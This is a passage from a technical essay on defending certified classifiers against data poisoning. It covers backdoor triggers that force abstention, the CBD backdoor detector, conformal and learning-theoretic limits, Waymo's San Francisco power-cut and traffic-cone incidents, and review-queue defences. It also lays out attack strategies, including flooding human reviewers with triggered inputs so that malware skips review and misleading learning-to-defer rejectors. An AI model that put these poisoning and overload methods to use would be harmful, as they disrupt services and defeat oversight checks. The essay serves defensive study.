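RAB, a method by Weber and colleagues, applies randomised smoothing to training. The defender makes many noisy copies of the whole training set, trains a classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. As in ordinary smoothing, a change of L2 length ρ lowers the exact certified radius by at most ρ, so the rule about spare tolerance also applies, apart from sampling error.

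That error matters more here than in ordinary smoothing because each vote requires training a new model. By the formula of Cohen and colleagues, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models certifies a radius of only about 2.5σ with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The distance also adds up over all the pixels in the training set. According to Levine and Feizi, an early version of RAB covered only attacks that leave labels unchanged, and its largest certificate on 13,007 MNIST digits was for two pixels. FullCert reports a similar figure for another smoothing method, two changed pixels in total across 100 training digits and the test image. A single white patch covers 16 pixels, and neither certificate comes close to covering the poison that Lorenz and colleagues used.

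### Detecting a backdoor before deployment

An operator could also avoid forced abstention by rejecting backdoored models. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, propose a detector that guarantees to flag certain backdoors, even if the attacker controlled the whole of training. It needs only the model and a small set of clean data:

1. Take one image from each class, add Gaussian noise many times over, and record what share of the noisy copies the model puts in each class.
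2. Average these shares over the images and note the largest. With ten classes, a clean model should give a value near 10 per cent. A backdoor with a target class raises that class's share, because the clean images lie close to triggered ones.
3. Train several harmless models on the clean data and compute the same number for each.
4. Raise an alarm if the suspect model's number is unusually high by comparison.

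The detector is certain to flag a backdoor with target class y if

Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Δ is the largest L2 change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, and s is the alarm threshold. π measures how reliably the trigger works under noise. For each chosen image with the trigger added, the model puts some share of the noisy copies in class y, and π is the lowest of these shares. With σ = 1, s = 0.3 and π = 0.99, the condition holds when Δ is below about 2.85. Triggers are easiest to catch when they work reliably and change the images only slightly.

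For triggers of up to 0.75 in L2 distance, the detector found all the backdoored traffic-sign models, and the guarantee covered 98 per cent of them. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, the detector found 72 per cent of the backdoored models, and the guarantee covered 40 per cent of all the backdoored models. The detector also wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean TinyImageNet models.

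Xiang and colleagues also bound the rate of false alarms, because a detector could catch every backdoor by flagging every model. The defender can discard the highest numbers from the harmless models before setting the threshold. Without this step, the bound approaches the chosen significance level, say 5 per cent, as the number of harmless models grows. Discarding a fifth of the numbers raises that limit to 24 per cent.

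Xiang and colleagues assume one trigger and one target class, so their guarantee doesn't cover a trigger with random labels. If the noisy copies of triggered digits spread evenly over ten classes, π is 0.1. The threshold s is at least 0.1, because the largest of ten shares can't be smaller. The right-hand side of the condition is then zero or negative, so no trigger satisfies it. Even if the noisy copies of each triggered digit fell mostly into one class, but that class varied from digit to digit, π would stay small because it measures the same class on every image.

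The exception could be the provably trained networks that seemed to give nearly all triggered digits the same label. But the white patch can change an image by 4, so the guarantee would apply only with a lot of noise, about σ = 1.4 or more for the values of s and π above.

### Sets of labels instead of single answers

Xiang and colleagues set their alarm threshold using conformal prediction, which compares a new case with a collection of known ones. The same technique can make a classifier return a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the system passes an input to a person whenever the set has more than one label, an attacker can cause abstention by enlarging the sets. A guarantee that the set contains the right label doesn't prevent this, because a set of all the labels always contains the right one.

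A simple counting argument bounds the damage that poison in the comparison data can do. In a hypothetical case, a defender has 1,000 examples, each scored by how badly its correct label fits, and wants sets that contain the correct label 90 per cent of the time. Without poison, each set includes every label whose score is no higher than the 901st lowest of the 1,000.

An attacker who replaces ten examples can shift the threshold by at most ten places either way. The defender can allow for this by using the 911th lowest score, which even under attack is never below the clean 901st or above the clean 921st. The share of inputs with several labels therefore can't exceed what the clean 921st score would give as a threshold. The calculation assumes that the model is clean and that the inputs carry no trigger.

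### Abstaining only where the possible rules disagree

Learning theory can give much stronger limits when the true rule belongs to a simple, known family. A robustly-reliable learner returns a label and the amount of poison up to which that label is certain to be right. It answers only where every rule that could still be true gives the same label.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule puts everything above some threshold in one class. The learner is given 1,000 labelled examples and a guarantee that an attacker has changed at most ten of the labels. It keeps every threshold that disagrees with at most ten labels, and abstains between the lowest and the highest of these. The true threshold is always among them, so every answer it gives is right.

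The attacker can't make the learner abstain on more than about 2 per cent of inputs. If the attacker changes c labels, a of them to the left of the true threshold and b to the right, the true threshold disagrees with c labels. Moving the threshold j examples to the left adds a disagreement for each unchanged label it passes and removes one for each changed label, so the new threshold disagrees with at least c + j − 2a labels. The learner keeps it only if it disagrees with at most ten, so j can be at most 10 − c + 2a. The limit on the right is 10 − c + 2b. Since a + b = c, the two limits add up to 20 examples out of 1,000.

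This abstention guarantee holds whichever labels are changed, but it depends on the true rule being a threshold. With large neural networks, which can fit almost any labels, the rules that could still be true would disagree on nearly every input, so the learner would almost always abstain.

Goel and colleagues extend the idea to a stream of inputs. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, restates their setting, corrects inaccuracies in their proofs and sets out the assumptions:

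1. The true rule belongs to a family of known complexity d, the largest number of inputs that rules in the family can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1.
2. Clean inputs are independent draws from one distribution.
3. In each round, the adversary chooses whether to insert an input before seeing the clean one.
4. After each prediction or abstention, the learner receives the correct label, even for inserted inputs, but never finds out which inputs were inserted.

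If the learner also knows the distribution, these assumptions give the bound of order d² log T mentioned earlier. The case of thresholds illustrates why the number of inserted inputs doesn't matter. The learner abstains between the highest input it knows to be in the lower class and the lowest it knows to be in the upper class, so it never makes a mistake. The i-th clean input can fall in this gap only if it is closer to the boundary than all earlier clean inputs on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/i. Inserted inputs can only narrow the gap, because their labels are correct.

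Adding these probabilities gives fewer than 20 expected abstentions on 10,000 clean inputs, and for thresholds the learner doesn't need to know the distribution. The learner does need the option to abstain here. Heinzler notes that when an adversary chooses the whole stream, error bounds depend on the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity that is infinite for thresholds.

The main obstacle to applying the limit to the attacks on certifiers is its assumption of correct labels, which random labels violate. Heinzler also analyses thresholds with noisy labels, but the noise is random rather than chosen by the attacker. The limit also doesn't count abstentions on inserted inputs, so an attacker could still fill a review queue with them.

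## Fallbacks in deployed systems and how to design them

Lorenz and colleagues tested their attacks only on models they trained themselves, not on a deployed certified system. Systems without certifiers also pass uncertain decisions to a fallback, and two cases from San Francisco show how this can go wrong in practice.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates driverless taxis. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, however, a taxi first sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply before moving.

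Waymo (2026) gave its account to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two documents give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
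| about 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to fetch the other cars. Some stops may have had other causes, such as heavy traffic. The backlog can't explain the car at the substation, because it was in the way well before requests surged.

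The surge left the remote workers short of time. SFCTA, San Francisco's transport planning agency, reports that Waymo also blamed it for slow answers on its hotline for emergency crews. City dispatchers called that hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

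Average demand would not have predicted the backlog. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). If every crossing had needed a 30-second confirmation, that would have been about 58 hours of work, which ten people could do in about six hours. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time. Either the requests came in bursts, or they took much longer than 30 seconds, or few of the assistants were free. Waymo's two accounts don't give the number of requests or the time each one took, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

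The power cut shows how a common cause can make many machines request help at once, but it is no evidence that poisoning works, because nobody had tampered with the cars' training. Driverless cars share their remote workers, so a sticker on a road sign could create a queue that wouldn't form if each car had its own driver.

### Traffic cones as a trigger

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel began stopping San Francisco's driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Waymo's and Cruise's cars treat cones as signs of an emergency, Mission Local (2023) reported. KQED described a car that flashed its orange side lights and then sat still. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) reported that a car stopped this way stays put until someone removes the cone, and counted dozens of such incidents.

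The protesters wanted to influence the state regulator, which was about to consider letting both companies expand. In a video that Fortune (2023) quoted, they told viewers to choose an empty car and promised that anyone could do it. Waymo called the protests "vandalism" in a statement carried by KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*.

This was a deliberate availability attack with a physical trigger. The protesters didn't have to plant the response in the cars because they exploited a precaution the cars already had. The reports don't describe an overloaded queue. Each cone took one car out of service and used up the time of whoever came to remove it, so stopping a hundred cars took a hundred cones, whereas a sticker on a busy road sign could affect every poisoned car that passed.

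A cone is also harder to defend against than a poisoned trigger in one respect. Real cones mark crashes and roadworks, so an operator can't simply teach the cars to ignore them. A poisoned trigger usually has no such meaning, so an operator who discovers it can remove it from inputs or retrain the model to ignore it.

### Whether people can carry the full load

Lorenz and colleagues recommend a fallback that can handle all of a system's traffic. Waymo's staffing gives an idea of what that would require if the fallback were people. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants served 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

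Suppose all 3,000 cars ask for help at the same moment, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seventy assistants can answer 140 cars a minute, so the last car waits about 21 minutes. To reach every car within two minutes, the company would need 750 assistants. If 70 are enough on an ordinary day, at least 680 of them would usually be idle. If a trigger made the cars ask again as soon as they had an answer, the company would need one assistant per car, about as many people as a taxi firm needs to drive a fleet that size.

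Having people handle the full load of a system that was meant to replace them is therefore too expensive, but a simpler model, a fixed rule or a refusal can handle it affordably. An operator can follow the recommendation by making one of these the last resort and sending only a limited number of cases to people. An attacker will then try to use up those people's time, so the operator has to decide whose cases they handle and what happens to everyone else's.

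### Quotas and priority queues

A quota limits how many reviews each user can cause. Each day, the earlier service receives 100,000 requests, abstains on 2 per cent of them and has reviewers who can handle 4,000 cases. If the requests come from 10,000 customers who send ten each, and the quota is one review per customer per day, an attacker needs about 2,170 accounts to fill the queue, whereas without the quota a single account could fill it with about 2,220 triggered requests.

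The quota also affects honest customers. Some of them will have two or more failed certificates on the same day by chance, and the service will turn away about 170 of their 2,000 cases.

An attacker can get around a quota by opening many accounts, so the quota's strength depends on how hard it is to open an account. Requiring a payment or proof of identity helps more than requiring an email address. Quotas don't help against a trigger in a shared software library, and they can even make things worse for honest developers who use the library, because cases the attacker caused use up their allowance. In a driving system, all requests come from the operator's own cars, so there are no outside accounts to limit.

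A priority queue doesn't turn anyone away at first, but lower-priority cases have to wait. Suppose the attacker sends 5,000 triggered requests a day, which adds 4,500 cases to the honest 2,000. Reviewers first take the 1,500 honest cases from established customers. That leaves 2,500 reviews for 500 honest cases from newcomers and 4,500 triggered requests. If reviewers pick among these at random, half of the newcomers' cases go unreviewed that day.

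The attacker will try to get to the front of the queue. If old accounts go first, the attacker can open accounts early or steal old ones. If urgent security updates go first, the attacker can describe every submission as one. Ranking cases by the model's confidence is even worse, because the attacker may control that confidence through the poisoned training data.

A priority channel also needs staff who stay available when requests surge elsewhere. Waymo had a dedicated line for emergency crews during the power cut, but the surge in requests from cars slowed it down.

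### Alarms on abstention

An operator can monitor the abstention rate and react before the fallback reaches capacity. In the example without quotas, the reviewers reach their limit when the overall rate rises from 2 to 3.9 per cent. An alarm set at 3 per cent would go off while they still had room for about 1,000 more cases. An attacker could stay just below the threshold, but this would only add some work for the reviewers, without creating a backlog.

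Waymo added an alarm of this kind after the power cut. It told the regulator that the alarm now alerts staff when requests about dead signals rise suddenly. That day, it could have saved at most about 55 minutes, the time between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Stopping new trips also doesn't clear the streets at once, as the reports to the city after 6 pm show.

Breaking the abstention rate down by source or by feature can reveal much more than the total. Suppose 2,270 of an app store's 100,000 daily submissions contain a library with the trigger, and certification fails on 90 per cent of them and on 2 per cent of all other apps. The library is then in 2 per cent of submissions but in 51 per cent of those that cause abstention. A program that compares these submissions with the full set would find the library quickly. If the trigger is a white patch in the corner of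 an image, the average of the images that failed certification would show an unusually bright corner. This search works only after the attacker has used the trigger.

The attacker could split the attack across several triggers, but using twenty would make it only slightly harder to detect. Each trigger would still appear in about 110 apps, and about 100 of those would fail certification instead of the expected two. A faint pattern spread across a whole image, like the one in the diffusion-model attack, would be harder to find because no single feature reveals it. An alarm on abstention will not detect poisoning that produces certified wrong answers, as it did in some of the provably trained digit classifiers.

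### Cheaper checks and separately trained models

An operator can place a second automatic check between the model and the person, slower than the model but much cheaper than the person. Suppose it costs 10 units per input, compared with 1 for the model and 1,000 for a person, and settles 80 per cent of the clean inputs that reach it. The table gives the average cost per input for the earlier abstention rates of 2 and 90 per cent.

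| Fallback | No triggered inputs | All inputs triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Person only | 21 | 901 |
| Check that also settles 80% of triggered inputs | 5.2 | 190 |
| Check that settles no triggered inputs | 5.2 | 910 |

The two kinds of check behave differently only when the attacker uses the trigger, so an operator who chooses a check by its performance on clean data can't tell which kind it is.

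A second certifier of the same type will probably certify few triggered inputs, as the digit test with DeepPoly suggests. An exact certifier could certify more of them, but not those where the poisoning has left a real adversarial example nearby. Slow checks also expose the system to the kind of attack that Crosby and Wallach described.

Training the fallback on different data addresses the cause of the abstentions, which is the poisoned training data. The patch barely affected the unpoisoned digit classifiers, so a second model trained on clean data should be able to classify most of the inputs on which the first abstains. The operator has to pay to collect a second dataset, and if it is smaller than the first, the fallback will be less accurate.

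The attacker has to poison both collections to defeat this arrangement. That may take no extra effort if both come from the same websites, but data that the operator's own staff collected would be harder to poison. Adding a second model also turns the system into a cascade, which can issue false certificates even when each certifier in it is sound. The operator therefore shouldn't offer the second model's certificate as a guarantee for the whole system.

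### Answering when the fallback is full

When the reviewers have no time left, the system can queue new cases, refuse them, or return the model's answer without a certificate. The last option keeps the service running, but it lets an attacker bypass the certifier.

In the example with 5,000 triggered requests a day, 6,500 cases reach reviewers who can handle 4,000. Suppose the app store reviews a random 4,000 and accepts the model's label for the other 2,500. An attacker alters a piece of malware until the model labels it harmless, and the certifier correctly abstains. The malware still has a 38 per cent chance of skipping review. If the attacker keeps sending the triggered requests and submits the malware once a day, it has a 91 per cent chance of getting through within five days.

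In this example, the attacker uses triggered requests only to fill the reviewers' queue, then relies on an ordinary adversarial example to get the malware into the store, so the malware doesn't need to carry the trigger. Overloading the reviewers therefore compromises the store's integrity as well as the reviewers' availability.

Refusing has its own dangers. A stationary car is a poor kind of refusal if an ambulance is behind it. Which option does less harm depends on the probability p that the model's answer is wrong. Answering is better when

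p × (loss from a wrong answer) < loss from refusing.

Suppose a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal. If the model is wrong on 30 per cent of the clean inputs it abstains on, under the rule the system should answer. But an attacker can fill the queue with inputs on which the model is wrong much more often. One poisoned digit classifier got 71 per cent of triggered images wrong, and at that rate the system should refuse. An operator who measured p on clean data would wrongly have the system answer when an attack had filled the queue with such inputs.

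Waymo has also reduced how often its cars request help. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This is safer than having a car decide for itself because the assistance queue is full. The mark gives the car new information, that the dark signals ahead are part of a real power cut, while a full queue is no evidence that the car's decision is right. The mark is worth protecting, since a false one would remove a check from every car in the region.

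Designers can also make refusals less disruptive. During the power cut, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. If each car could pull over and park automatically, it would have a last resort that still works when all the remote workers are busy, as long as it can find somewhere to park.

### Systems that learn when to defer

The systems described so far abstain by a fixed rule. In learning to defer, a system instead learns from data which inputs to pass on and to whom. It usually weighs the risk of a wrong answer against a penalty for consulting each expert.

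In the two-stage version, the developer first trains the model and chooses the experts, then trains a separate function, the rejector, to assign each input to the model or an expert. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* describes two attacks that mislead the rejector by making small changes to the input. An untargeted attack sends the input to any unsuitable recipient, while a targeted attack sends it to a particular one, perhaps to overload that expert or because the expert charges per case and shares the money with the attacker.

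The paper's defence, SARD, adds a penalty during training. The penalty grows with how much a small change to the input can alter the gaps between the rejector's scores for the different recipients. An early version of the paper reports the system's accuracy on CIFAR-100 photographs, with three simulated experts, the third of them weak:

| Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Towards expert 1 | Towards expert 2 | Towards expert 3 |
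|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 72.8% | 17.2% | 54.4% | 45.4% | 13.4% |
| SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 62.4% | 62.1% | 64.8% |

SARD lost nearly 6 points of accuracy without an attack but gained far more under one. Its theory shows that minimising the training loss also brings the rejector close to the best achievable performance under attack. This result holds on average and doesn't certify where any single input will go.

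Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of an attack meant to overload an expert. If the attacker sends every input to a good expert, accuracy may stay high while the expert's queue grows without limit. With SARD, accuracy under the attack towards the weak expert stayed close to normal, so most inputs probably didn't reach that expert. Accuracy is weaker evidence for the two stronger experts, because it could stay high even if most inputs did reach them. The consultation fee doesn't account for overload either, because it stays the same however many cases an expert has already handled that day.

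*Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that learn to classify and to defer at the same time. For classification, one network scores every class and every expert, and the system chooses the option with the highest score. If the earlier example, with class scores of 2.5, 1.1 and −0.2, also had an expert with a score of 2.3, the system would predict class 1, but raising the expert's score by 0.3 would make it defer. An attacker can also block a deferral that would have prevented a mistake, so the same weakness threatens both availability and integrity.

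Montreuil and colleagues' defence trains against a separate worst-case change for each possible outcome (a class or an expert). This is stricter than training against only the single most damaging change. They report better robustness to both kinds of attack, with competitive accuracy on clean data.

Both defences cover small changes to inputs at run time, and neither study poisoned the training data. A rejector learns from records of how well the model and the experts performed, so an attacker who could tamper with those records might teach it to defer whenever a trigger appears.

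### What the EU and NIST texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, whatever the poisoner's aim. Its provision on manipulated inputs is narrower, because it refers to inputs designed to make a model err, and a forced abstention is arguably not an error. But the article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's performance, which could cover inputs that force abstention.

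These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

NIST's 2025 taxonomy has no legal force, but its broad notion of availability attacks includes deliberate interference that stops other people from getting timely and reliable access to a service. Filling a review queue fits that description well, even though the taxonomy puts backdoors under integrity. The taxonomy also covers attacks that use up computing time or energy through computationally demanding queries, and these resemble an attack on a slow fallback.

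Neither text says how much traffic a backup must be able to carry. San Francisco comes closer in its SFMTA filing, where it asks California to require emergency plans from operators of driverless cars, with greater demands on larger fleets. Operators would have to test the plans with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. An operator of a certified system could run a similar drill by making certification fail on every input for an hour and seeing what the fallback does.
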